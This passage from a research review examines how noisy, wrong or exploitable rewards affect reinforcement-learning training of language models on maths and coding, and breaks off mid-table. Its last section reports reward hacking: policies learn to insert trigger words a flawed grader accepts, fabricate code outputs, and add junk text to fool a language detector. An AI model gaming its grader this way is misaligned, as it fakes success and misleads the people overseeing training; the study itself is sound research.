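The sweep also shows that some of the gain on MBPP needed no useful information from the tests. With both rates at 50%, J is zero, yet the best score was 78.1, a gain about 70% as large as the best clean one. The format penalty probably produced most of that gain, since early answers often ran out of tokens before reaching any code. In the main sweep, runs with 50% flips peaked at 59.9 on average, which is only about a quarter of the clean gain. By either estimate, part of the tolerance on MBPP, as on MATH-500, comes from skills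 that the noise did not affect.

### Why flipping single answers can cost more

Plesner and colleagues compared their four kinds of noise at a rate of 10%. Each cell in the table below gives the best score, then the score at the last evaluation, with the number of runs in brackets.

| Noise at 10% | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0, 88.4 (4) | 90.5, 88.4 (3) |
| Whole group | 89.1, 88.3 (6) | 90.0, 89.5 (3) |
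| One test for the whole group | 89.3, 88.1 (2) | 89.1, 86.9 (1) |
| All tests for one answer | 86.4, 86.3 (2) | 86.6, 83.5 (1) |
| Each verdict separately | 85.4, 85.2 (2) | 87.5, 86.4 (1) |

Noise applied to each answer separately lowered the best score by 3.0 to 4.6 points and the final score by 2.0 to 4.9. Noise shared by the whole group usually lowered scores by one point or less. The sizes of these drops are uncertain because each setting had only one or two runs, but both models show the same pattern.

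The average advantage does not explain the difference between flipping whole groups and flipping single answers. In the earlier example of eight answers, two of them right, the gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is 2.31 with clean rewards. Flipping 10% of whole groups reduces the expected gap to 1.85, and flipping 10% of single answers reduces it to 1.80.

A more likely explanation involves groups in which all the answers are equally good. Late in training, many groups consist of 16 programs that pass every test. Flipping the rewards of the whole group makes every reward 0, and flipping one test for the whole group makes every reward two thirds. The rewards stay equal in both cases, so the model does not change. But flipping each answer's reward separately, with a 10% chance, marks at least one right answer as wrong in 81% of these groups. When exactly one is marked wrong, it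 gets an advantage of −3.87. Flipping each test verdict separately at the same rate makes the rewards unequal in 99% of these groups. The resulting updates move the model in random directions, and whole-group noise never produces them. Plesner and colleagues note more generally that single flips can change the ranking of answers within a group, but they did not test which mechanism matters.

Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite, arguing without an experiment that flipping single answers only makes rewards sparser, which slows learning but hardly affects the final result. That may be closer to true for PPO, where groups of equally good answers have no special protection that a flip could remove.

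El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, also flipped the rewards for single answers, but at higher rates, and some models lost much more accuracy. The table shows accuracy on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes, after training without correction for the noise.

| Model | Clean | FPR 10%, FNR 20% (J = 0.7) | FPR 30%, FNR 40% (J = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
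| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |

Here Llama withstood the noise and Qwen did not, the reverse of what Lv and colleagues found, which makes it hard to argue that Qwen models are robust and Llama models fragile in general. The setup probably accounts for some of the damage. El Mansouri and colleagues trained without clipping and with a KL penalty, and theory predicts that noisy runs end lower with such a penalty. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy result by about 6 points. Neither the penalty nor the lack of clipping explains why Llama lost so little. Perhaps clean training had improved it only slightly, so there was little improvement for the noise to remove.

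### What injected flips leave out

In these experiments the errors are symmetric or occur at chosen rates, and the policy cannot exploit them, because no phrase or format makes a false reward more likely. Plesner and colleagues also redrew the errors each time a problem returned, whereas a real test suite that misses a bug misses it every time. If 20% of the MBPP problems had permanently inverted verdicts, the model would receive 33 reversed updates on each of them and no correct ones, and repetition would make the damage worse. The experiment by Lv and colleagues does not test this difference, since its 150 steps used at most a third of the questions and none would have come up twice.

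Real errors also cluster in ways that neither kind of flip reproduces. Esther Xin, in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, estimates that a rule-based checker's verdicts on eight answers to one question contain about as much independent error as 1.7 separate verdicts. The clustering was strong for answers with square roots and absent for answers with units. This makes real errors seem closer to whole-group noise than to single flips, but they are more likely to set all of a group's rewards to 0 than to invert them. A checker that cannot parse square roots rejects right answers along with wrong ones, so the model learns nothing from the question. To invert the rewards, the checker would also have to accept every wrong answer, which is hard to imagine outside an experiment.

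Flipping rewards at random isolates the effect of the error rate, because the experimenter can change the rate and hold everything else fixed. When Plesner and colleagues instead used two language models as judges, the rate, direction and pattern of the errors all differed between the judges, so the researchers could not tell which difference made one judge worse for training. Experiments with random flips, however, show only how much harm a given error rate does when the errors have no pattern that the model can learn.

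The evidence is mixed on whether real reward errors do more harm than flipped rewards at the same rate. In its main experiment, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MBPP for 400 steps, using either the original tests, which accept some wrong programs, or a much larger set. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on held-out problems was only 0.2 points lower than with the larger set.

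Natural errors did more damage when Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to give helpful answers to open-ended questions. The graders were learned reward models that were 85%, 75% or 65% accurate on held-out human ratings, and GPT-4o compared the resulting policies on 200 questions. The policy trained with the 85% grader beat the one trained with the 75% grader by a net 4% of comparisons, and the one trained with the 65% grader by 25%. The 65% grader's error rate of 35% was below the 40% that Qwen2.5-7B had tolerated in mathematics, but its scores also bunched around the middle of the scale, so it separated good answers from bad ones less sharply even when it ranked them correctly. Giving low-scoring answers a small bonus for reasoning phrases cut the 25% deficit to 8%.

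## Why some models improve even on random rewards

Some of the gains under flipped rewards did not depend on the verdicts. Researchers can measure such gains by training on rewards unrelated to correctness.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with different rewards. They used GRPO for 300 steps on a large set of mathematics problems. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

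| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | it matches the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | it matches that most common answer, on problems where that answer is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains a non-empty box for the final answer | 13.8 |

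Random rewards have a J of zero, so the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts no tendency to improve. Improvement on incorrect labels is even harder to reconcile with the theory. Training on these labels rewards some wrong answers and no right ones, which makes J negative, and the theory then predicts collapse. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong labels are close to the truth and so reward reasoning that is mostly sound, and that matching any label requires a readable final answer. Some of the labels may also have been right. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 16.4% of labels built from a model's wrong answers turned out to be correct.

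The gains did not carry over to other model families. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or lost accuracy on random, incorrect and format rewards. The gains also did not fully carry over to newer questions. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and ground-truth rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models in the study, the rewards other than ground truth changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

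### Clipping and the model's existing habits

Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it wrote the expected output itself. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift alone would have added about 10 points to overall accuracy, roughly half the gain from training.

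A prompt alone can produce much of the same improvement. When Shao and colleagues made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", accuracy rose by 15.0 points without any training. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, but those answers were less accurate than its others, and the same prompt lowered its accuracy by 19.4 points. Strengthening a common habit therefore helps only if the habit leads to more accurate answers. Denying rewards to answers with code removed the gain from the format reward, but the incorrect labels still produced their full gain on MATH-500, so code use does not explain all of the improvement.

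Clipping could explain why random rewards strengthen a model's existing tendencies. On average, random rewards push a token's probability up and down equally until it passes a clipping limit, after which only pushes back toward the old value have an effect. The limits are usually 20% above and below the old probability. A token that starts at 0.85 cannot reach its upper limit of 1.02, so any average push on it is upward. A token that starts at 0.5 can cross both of its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, and has no such bias. Over many updates, the choices that the model already favored should become more common.

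Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in the original version of *Spurious Rewards*, but attributed the gains to clipping in the 2026 revision. When they disabled clipping in three ways, random rewards produced no robust gain in 650 steps. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that accuracy also stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms that do not clip, while GRPO raised accuracy with one random seed and lowered it with another. In their test with two options of equal average reward, GRPO shifted probability toward the option that was more likely at the start.

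Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the training with the same main settings and got nearly the opposite result. Runs often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes, and conclude that the correction is too small to teach the model anything.

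That conclusion goes too far, because the calculation compares only sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the unclipped part points in a new random direction at each update, so its total effect grows with the square root of the number of updates. The total effect of a steady push grows in proportion to the number of updates, so a push one seventeenth as large would catch up after about 300 updates.

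The training runs are better evidence. Both teams found that training without clipping is erratic and that some unclipped runs improve a great deal. Clipping is therefore not necessary for a gain, though it may make one more likely. Chen and colleagues also found that the policy's choices became more concentrated with clipping and more varied without it. Accuracy rose in some runs of both kinds, so the gain does not depend on the choices becoming more concentrated.

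### Memorized test questions

Another possibility is that the model had seen the test questions in pretraining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, neither model completed a single problem. (Qwen2.5-7B, which Lv and colleagues used in their experiments with flipped rewards, completed 21.2% of the MATH-500 problems.)

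Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic expressions and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them. With correct rewards, which gave partial credit for close answers, the model improved steadily until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve the model, and inverted rewards quickly destroyed its ability.

This result fits the contamination explanation, but the clipping explanation also predicts it. Wu and colleagues point out that memorized answers consist of high-probability tokens, which clipping favors, while a typical token in the ten-step calculations had a probability of about 0.5. Random rewards may therefore have failed because the tokens in the model's calculations had lower probabilities, rather than because the model had no memorized answers.

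In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of recall inside the model. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on incorrect rewards, the probability it assigned to the MATH-500 answers rose, but the probability it assigned to the full text of questions and answers fell. In Llama, both fell. Yan and colleagues traced the effect to layers 18 to 20 of the Qwen model and could strengthen or weaken it by scaling the activity of particular neurons.

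The intervention is good evidence that these layers matter, but weaker evidence of memorization. Yan and colleagues count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, but any question the model really learned to solve would also meet that definition. They also chose MinervaMath as one of their two contaminated benchmarks because its scores shifted so much. In the test by Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 0.37% of MinervaMath problems, so a large gain does not seem to require word-for-word recall.

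Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, provide the clearest case of a gain without leaked answers. They trained OLMo-2-7B on newly generated arithmetic word problems, starting from copies of the model saved at different stages of its original training. Twelve of these copies came from a late phase that used more selective data. One of them, saved early in that phase, started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards over eight runs, mostly because four runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. But the average change across the twelve copies ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three gained more than 10. A model can therefore improve without memorized answers, though they probably enlarge the gain on older benchmarks.

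### Stronger models

Chen and colleagues argue that the strength of the model matters more than clipping or contamination. Random rewards take some of the advantage that right answers should receive and give it to wrong ones. In a group of G answers, c of them right, the expected loss to the right answers before dividing by the standard deviation is

c(G − c)/G

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if 8 are right and 1.75 if 14 are right. Chen and colleagues infer that random rewards do less damage to stronger models, which are therefore more likely to improve.

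The formula may help explain why accuracy fluctuates less in a strong model, but it doesn't explain why accuracy would rise. It gives the same value, 1.75, for a weak model with only 2 right answers. The expected loss also equals the entire advantage that correct grading would have given the right answers, as it must when J is zero.

Their experiments do suggest that a model's strength matters. A Llama model trained on a stronger reasoning model's answers improved on random rewards. In one run without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% before training broke down. The small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving when its training problems came from past AIME contests, while the larger QwQ-32B still improved on them. However, these results do not rule out memorization, because QwQ also comes from the Qwen team, and Chen and colleagues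 acknowledge that both the Llama model's base and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500.

A stronger model can gain more from random rewards than a weaker one even when both train on the same answers, so strong models don't gain only because most of their answers are right. Mao and colleagues showed this with two copies of OLMo-2-7B, one with 2.5% accuracy and the other with 13.5%. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each combination of copy and answers. On the weaker copy's answers, the weaker copy gained 0.6 points and the stronger one 4.5. Both gained more on the stronger copy's answers, the weaker copy by 2.9 points and the stronger one by 13.7.

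In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the text of every training question with random tokens, keeping only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Nonsense questions cannot teach arithmetic, so the model must already have had an ability it was not using reliably. Mao and colleagues accept that the change may be superficial, such as a better way of producing answers.

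The sensitivity of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to its prompt supports the same conclusion. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, from the team that reported the random-reward result, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format lowers the untrained model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restores the score it gets without that format. When a small change in how a model answers can raise its score this much, random updates may sometimes produce that change by chance, which would also explain why results differ so much between seeds.

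### Controls for a claim of tolerance

As with the phrase rewards of Lv and colleagues, the fair baseline for a noisy grader is the score that an uninformative reward reaches. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that leaves only 7.7 of the 29.1 points from correct rewards for correct verdicts to explain. The subtraction is rough, since a noisy grader may not trigger the same change in habits as a random one, but without it the claim of tolerance means little. A convincing test needs several controls:

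- Runs with random rewards and with format rewards, under the same settings and with several seeds. The average is the right baseline, because picking the best run by its test score lets the correct answers back in.
- The untrained model's score with a suitable prompt and answer format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely read papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most understated the starting score. In some cases the trained model was worse than the properly tested original. The trained model needs the same careful evaluation, since a better prompt may raise its score too.
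- Models from several families, including at least one that does not improve on random rewards.
- Test questions newer than the model, or freshly generated ones, together with a check for memorization such as the one Wu and colleagues used.

Gupta and Joshi also recommend most of these controls. Some of the experiments with flipped rewards use more of them than others. Rad and colleagues included a grader with a J of zero, and the model barely improved under it, so most of the gain under their better graders depended on the verdicts. Lv and colleagues' results show why one baseline is not enough. Qwen2.5-7B failed to learn from 50% flips, which suggests that its score with 40% flips reflects real tolerance, but it scored almost as high when trained with only the phrase rewards.

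Nearly the whole field relies on Qwen models, which appear in 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy. Most of the tasks are mathematical, and the trained models rarely exceed 32 billion parameters. Shao and colleagues found that smaller models were less likely to benefit from random rewards, so gains that don't depend on correct verdicts could be larger in models above that size.

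## The case that wrong answer keys do lasting damage

When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on labels that were all supposed to be wrong, it gained 24.1 points on MATH-500, only 5 fewer than with correct labels. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) reply that many of those labels were right. After removing the right ones, they found that the model fell further behind one trained on correct labels, and they concluded that no share of wrong labels is safe.

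### Rechecking the wrong labels

The labels were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked wrong. The problems came from DeepScaleR, a mathematics training set. Zhu and Kang read 20 of the labels and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers and the key listed only one. In other cases the label and the key gave the same quantity in different notation, and the checker missed the match.

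They then checked the whole set:

1. GPT-5 Pro received each problem with its key and listed every correct answer.
2. Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, compared the supposedly wrong label with that list.
3. GPT-5 looked again at the labels that still seemed wrong, to catch differences in notation.
4. The researchers inspected 100 of GPT-5's verdicts, added the mistakes they found to its instructions, and repeated the process with a new sample. The final 100 contained no mistakes, which puts the error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

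This removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems. A false answer on GPT-5 Pro's list could at worst remove a label that really was wrong. A correct answer missing from the list would do more harm, because a right label could then stay in the set. A few right labels may have stayed. If only 16.4% of the original labels were right, a random sample of 20 would contain 8 or more right labels about 1% of the time.

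### Training on labels that are really wrong

Zhu and Kang trained the same model with GRPO for three passes through the data, about 600 steps, without a KL penalty. The model trained with every label wrong scored lower than the one trained on correct labels, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another mathematics competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box, and did worse on some tests. The AIME and AMC tests included exams newer than the model, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

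The correct labels in the old dataset probably explain only part of the difference from the earlier result. The gap on MATH-500 grew from 5 points to 9, but Zhu and Kang also changed the batch size, group size and learning rate. In their runs with partly wrong labels, the average loss over five benchmarks rose from 1.5 points at 10% noise to 9.8 at 100%. If the loss rises linearly with noise, having 16.4% of the labels right would reduce it by about 1.5 points, less than half of the 4-point change in the gap. Training on the uncleaned labels under the new settings would show how much the cleaning mattered.

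The damage was greater when the model had several attempts. When trained on only wrong labels, it beat the untrained model at pass@1 but fell behind by up to 6.1 points at larger k. Training on correct labels raised pass@k at every k. So the wrong labels slightly improved the model's first answers but reduced the range of problems it could solve.

Its answers were also shorter, averaging 932 tokens on AIME compared with 1,343 after training on correct labels. Zhu and Kang take this as a sign of weaker reasoning, which is plausible on hard problems, but short answers alone don't prove it.

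None of the five modified algorithms tested at 50% noise repaired the damage, including *DAPO* and a method that corrects rewards using the true noise rate. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark.

Random labels did the most harm. When Zhu and Kang replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, such as integers from 1 to 1,000, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started, even though they stopped training early. Accidental matches may have dominated the training. A random number rarely matches any of the model's answers, and a group with no matches gives no update, but each step used 1,024 answers, so an occasional match was likely. In a group of 16, a lone match gets an advantage of +3.87, and there were almost no correct updates to offset it.

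### Human errors in database queries

Zhu and Kang also tested errors that people had made. BIRD is a collection of database questions, each paired with a SQL query that should retrieve the answer. The researchers drew 600 training items at random. One author proposed corrections, a second checked them, and a third settled disagreements. They corrected 372 items, or 62%.

They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original items and on the corrected ones. The reward was 1 if the model's query returned the same result as the reference query. On a corrected test set, the models trained on the original items scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected items.

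This is the most practically relevant result in the paper, because the errors are natural and the models are much larger than in most of this research. But it does not show that the wrong queries misled the models. A wrong reference query may return something that no model would produce, in which case the models learn nothing from that item. The original set had only 228 items that needed no correction, while the corrected set had about 600 usable ones, and that shortage may explain some of the performance gap. Training on the 228 items alone would separate the two effects. The comparison also measures the gain from correction, so training on the original data may also have improved the models.

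### How a wrong key differs from a flipped reward

A wrong key breaks the condition, in the theory of Rad and colleagues, that J be positive on each question. The grader rejects all right answers, so the FNR is 1, and

J = 1 − FPR − 1 = −FPR

where the FPR is the share of wrong answers that happen to match the key. J is therefore zero if the model never gives the key's answer, and negative if it sometimes does.

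Suppose the model gives 16 answers to a question whose key is wrong: 6 are right, 5 match the wrong key and 5 are wrong in other ways. None of the right answers is rewarded and half of the wrong ones are, so J is −0.5. The five answers that match the key each get an advantage of +1.48, and all the others, including the right ones, get −0.67. The key is still wrong the next time the question comes up, so training pushes the model toward the same wrong answer again.

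If the program redraws the flips each time it grades an answer, the errors average out with more training, because J stays positive on every question at any flip rate below 50%. When 40% of the answer keys are wrong, however, the grader is perfect on 60% of the questions and useless or misleading on the rest, and more training repeats the same errors.

A wrong label is in one respect milder than a flip, because it rewards only the wrong answers that match it, while a flip rewards every wrong answer in the group. Gupta and Joshi cite a run that used the model's own majority answers as labels. At the start, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. A dataset with 50% wrong labels can therefore produce far fewer than 50% wrong rewards.

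### Wrong answers that the model does and does not give

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, tested this distinction directly. They call a wrong label active if the model sometimes gives that answer and inactive if it never does. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems, with eight answers to each. They used strings the model was unlikely to write as inactive noise and wrong answers it had just given as active noise. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The untrained model scored 24.8%.

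| Share of wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Inactive labels acted like missing data. Even with 720 of the 800 problems useless, the model gained 11.4 points. Active labels did more damage, and when they made up 90% of the labels, the model ended up worse than before training.

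Training on majority answers, without an answer key, reached 36.9%. Most runs in the table with at least half the labels wrong did about as well, so their gains are weak evidence that the model was learning from the correct labels.

The difference between active and inactive noise also varied between models. At 50% noise, it was 0.6 points for the 4B model, 6.3 for Qwen3-8B-Base and 6.1 for a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. On three tests outside competition mathematics, the 4B model scored 57.2% with inactive noise and 49.1% with active noise, so wrong mathematics labels can harm performance elsewhere.

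Yang and colleagues noticed that early in training, the model's most common answer became more accurate on wrongly labeled problems at about the same rate as on correctly labeled ones. They attribute this to shared parameters, since learning to solve one problem helps with others. Their theory gives a critical share of wrong labels:

ρ_c = γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labeled problems, and γ measures how much an update on a correctly labeled problem helps with a wrongly labeled one. When the share of wrong labels is below the critical share ρ_c, the right answer becomes more likely relative to the wrong label. If the two advantages are equal, the critical share is 50% when γ is 1 and 20% when γ is 0.25. Inactive labels produce no advantages, so G_n is zero and the critical share is 100%. This is consistent with the middle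 column of the table, which shows no collapse. The theory covers only early training, and using it to predict a threshold for a real model requires measuring γ first.

Their remedy, online label refinement, uses the early improvement. After a few passes, the program replaces a label with the model's most common answer if that answer's share of the samples has been rising by more than five percentage points per pass and it has also been the most common answer over the problem's history. The replacements were right more than 90% of the time. Averaged over the five noise levels, the method added 3.6 points with inactive noise and 3.9 with active noise.

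These gains may depend heavily on the choice of threshold. With 50% active noise, the chosen threshold of five percentage points raised accuracy by 6.4 points, but the five other thresholds changed it by between −0.1 and +1.9. With inactive noise, the method helped at every threshold, but the chosen one again did far better, adding 8.8 points compared with 1.6 to 4.1 for the others. A real effect would not normally depend so sharply on one setting, so the smaller gains are probably a better guide to what another team would find.

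### Whether the damage feeds on itself

Zhu and Kang attribute their results to a "confirmation bias loop". The wrong labels are answers that the model already tends to give, so it earns rewards easily and training does little to push it toward alternatives. As evidence, they report that the average training reward was 149% higher with wrong labels than with correct ones, and that the model's choices were less varied. The higher reward partly results from the design, because the wrong labels came from the model itself.

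The timing of the damage is better evidence. When all labels were wrong, average accuracy peaked near step 200 and then declined, while the model trained on correct labels kept improving until about step 600. One pass through the 12,769 problems in batches of 64 takes about 200 steps, so the model improved while it was seeing each wrong label for the first time and got worse once the labels repeated. Other things also change during training, but we would expect this pattern if repetition makes wrong labels harmful.

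A stronger feedback loop can arise when the model supplies new labels as it trains. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a model trained on its own majority answers improved and then collapsed. The accuracy of those answers fell steadily before the collapse. Excluding the wrong labels from training kept performance stable, which shows that they caused the collapse, since excluding them added no correct ones. But a fixed answer key can't get worse as the model does, so the result probably overstates the danger of ordinary label errors.

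*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, 2026) gives a reason to expect less damage. In batches of practical size, less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to a question comes from that question's own update, and the rest comes from other questions. A wrong label therefore matters only if the errors on many questions push the model in the same direction, and Wilson found that errors in majority-vote labels did so no more than random rewards. That would explain why a minority of wrong labels does little harm, since the correct updates add up and the mistaken ones mostly cancel. When every label is wrong, there are no correct updates to add up. Wilson's measurements describe single updates, though, and training on true rewards still ended ahead, so small errors may accumulate over a long run.

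### How much this conflicts with the flip experiments

Zhu and Kang object that Lv and colleagues flipped rewards at random, while a rule with a wrong answer key makes the same mistake every time. They are right that these are different kinds of noise, and Gupta and Joshi use the same distinction to reconcile the two papers. The flip experiments therefore cannot show that a faulty answer key is safe. But Zhu and Kang did not repeat those experiments, so their results do not refute them.

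"Good enough" and "destructive" here describe losses of about the same size. Flipping 40% of the rewards lowered MATH-500 scores by 3.8 points in Lv and colleagues' experiments, and 50% wrong labels lowered scores by more than 3 points in Zhu and Kang's. The models and algorithms differed, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

A more direct conflict comes from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), which also replaced correct labels with the model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of labels wrong, accuracy stayed close to the result with clean labels in most settings. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% in mathematics and science, but accuracy fell at 50% for Llama and for Qwen on graph problems. Llama's training reward on mathematics was nearly the same at every noise level, which suggests that it was learning the wrong answers as readily as the right ones.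 Tolerance of these wrong labels therefore depends heavily on the model and the subject, and Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiments used only one model.

Their claim that no noise level is safe means only that they measured some loss at every level, compared with clean labels. At 10% noise the loss was 1.5 points, and if the five benchmarks count equally, a single question on one year's AIME moves the average by two thirds of a point. Ten percent is a realistic error rate for a carefully made dataset. Gupta and Joshi cite 11% for the reference solutions in HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems.

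A model that loses 1.5 points because one label in ten is wrong can still have improved a great deal. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, training on correct labels beat even the stricter baseline, a format reward, by roughly 3 to 9 points, depending on the benchmark. A 1.5-point loss would leave about half of that advantage at the low end of the range and more than four fifths at the high end.

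## Errors that the model can learn to trigger

An exploitable error, such as accepting any answer that contains a particular word, rewards the policy on every question once the policy has learned the trigger, whereas a wrong answer key rewards a wrong answer to only one question. A rare exploitable error can therefore do more harm than a frequent random one. The clearest evidence comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, in which Kazuki Egashira and colleagues planted errors in an otherwise perfect grader.

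### Planted errors in a perfect grader

Egashira and colleagues trained two models to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, a task that a program can check exactly. Training ran for 500 steps with the *DAPO* recipe, sampling four answers to each of 64 questions per step. Every question was new, so the policy could not memorize answers. Some graders made random errors, while others made an error whenever a fixed trigger appeared. For example, one grader accepted every answer that contained the word "python", and another did the same for "Certainly". The table shows pass@1 on 500 new questions.

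| Grader's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers that contain "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
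| Accepts answers that contain "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| (Untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, as Rad and colleagues' theory predicts. However, OLMo was still 13.5 points behind when the grader rejected half of its correct answers. The two trigger words did far more damage, and in different ways.

When any answer containing "Certainly" was rewarded, the policy began its answers with the word and then usually solved the problem correctly. Once nearly every answer contained the word, all the answers in a group earned the same reward, so the updates stopped and accuracy levelled off. The Qwen model could still solve 90.0% of the problems within 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after training with clean rewards. But the rise in accuracy from 20.6% overstates the improvement, because the untrained model scores 53.3% when its sampling is made less random.

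With "python", the policy wrote code that it could not run and then made up the result. Its pass@16, the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts, fell from 86.2% before training to 4.0%, so it had lost the ability to solve them rather than just using it less often. The same three outcomes (delay, plateau and collapse) appeared across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

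A grader that makes fewer mistakes at first can also produce a worse policy. When the grader accepted answers close to the correct value, by about step 50 it was accepting almost every wrong answer, and training stalled. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range by allowing errors on only one side of the correct value. This grader initially made fewer mistakes, but the policies trained on it ended up worse, especially OLMo, probably because they learned to aim too high or too low.

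False negatives with a trigger are much less dangerous because the policy can learn to avoid the trigger. In an extreme test, the grader rejected every answer written in English. At first it rejected nearly all right answers, so its J was close to zero, but this only delayed training. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive text that confused the language detector.

### How a grader with a J of 0.95 can fail

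Suppose that 4% of a policy's answers contain a trigger and are always wrong, and that one in five of the other answers is right. A grader accepts every answer that contains the trigger and judges the rest correctly. It rejects no right answers and accepts about 5% of wrong ones, so its J is 0.95.

An answer with the trigger always earns 1, and an answer without it earns 0.2 on average. In a large group, trigger answers and correct answers both get an advantage of +1.82. But unlike answering every question correctly, writing the trigger on every question can take only a small change to the policy. The next table shows what happens as the trigger becomes more common, assuming the other answers stay 20% accurate.

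| Answers with the trigger | Training reward | Accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 23% | 19% | 0.95 |
| 50% | 60% | 10% | 0.44 |
| 90% | 92% | 2% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The grader never changes, but its J falls because the policy writes more of the answers that the grader misjudges. J never drops below zero, so the theory for random errors predicts improvement until the very end. That theory treats all wrong answers alike, but here one kind of wrong answer earns as much as a right one. In real training, the other answers would improve in the meantime, so the sound method would compete with the trigger. But the sound method can never earn a reward above 1, which the trigger earns from the start.

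A grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones at random has a J of 0.4. With this grader, the trigger answers earn 0.3 on average, and the others earn 0.38. Right answers earn 0.7 on average wherever they occur, so the reward for the other answers rises as they become more accurate. The policy learns more slowly than with a perfect grader, but it still learns to give right answers. In the experiment above, the random grader with a J of 0.5 brought Qwen to within 3.4 points of the clean result.

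### Which triggers take over

Egashira and colleagues found that two properties of a trigger largely determine its effect. One is how often the trigger appears in the policy's answers before training. The other is its conditional advantage,

C(t) = average of A*ᵢ over the answers that contain trigger t

where A*ᵢ is the advantage that a correct grader would give answer i. C(t) is positive if answers with the trigger are right more often than the rest, and negative if they are wrong more often.

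To test this, they looked for three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's answers. They trained a separate policy for each of 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and for about as many with a negative one. Each policy's grader accepted any answer containing that policy's phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern.

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
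|---|---|---|---|
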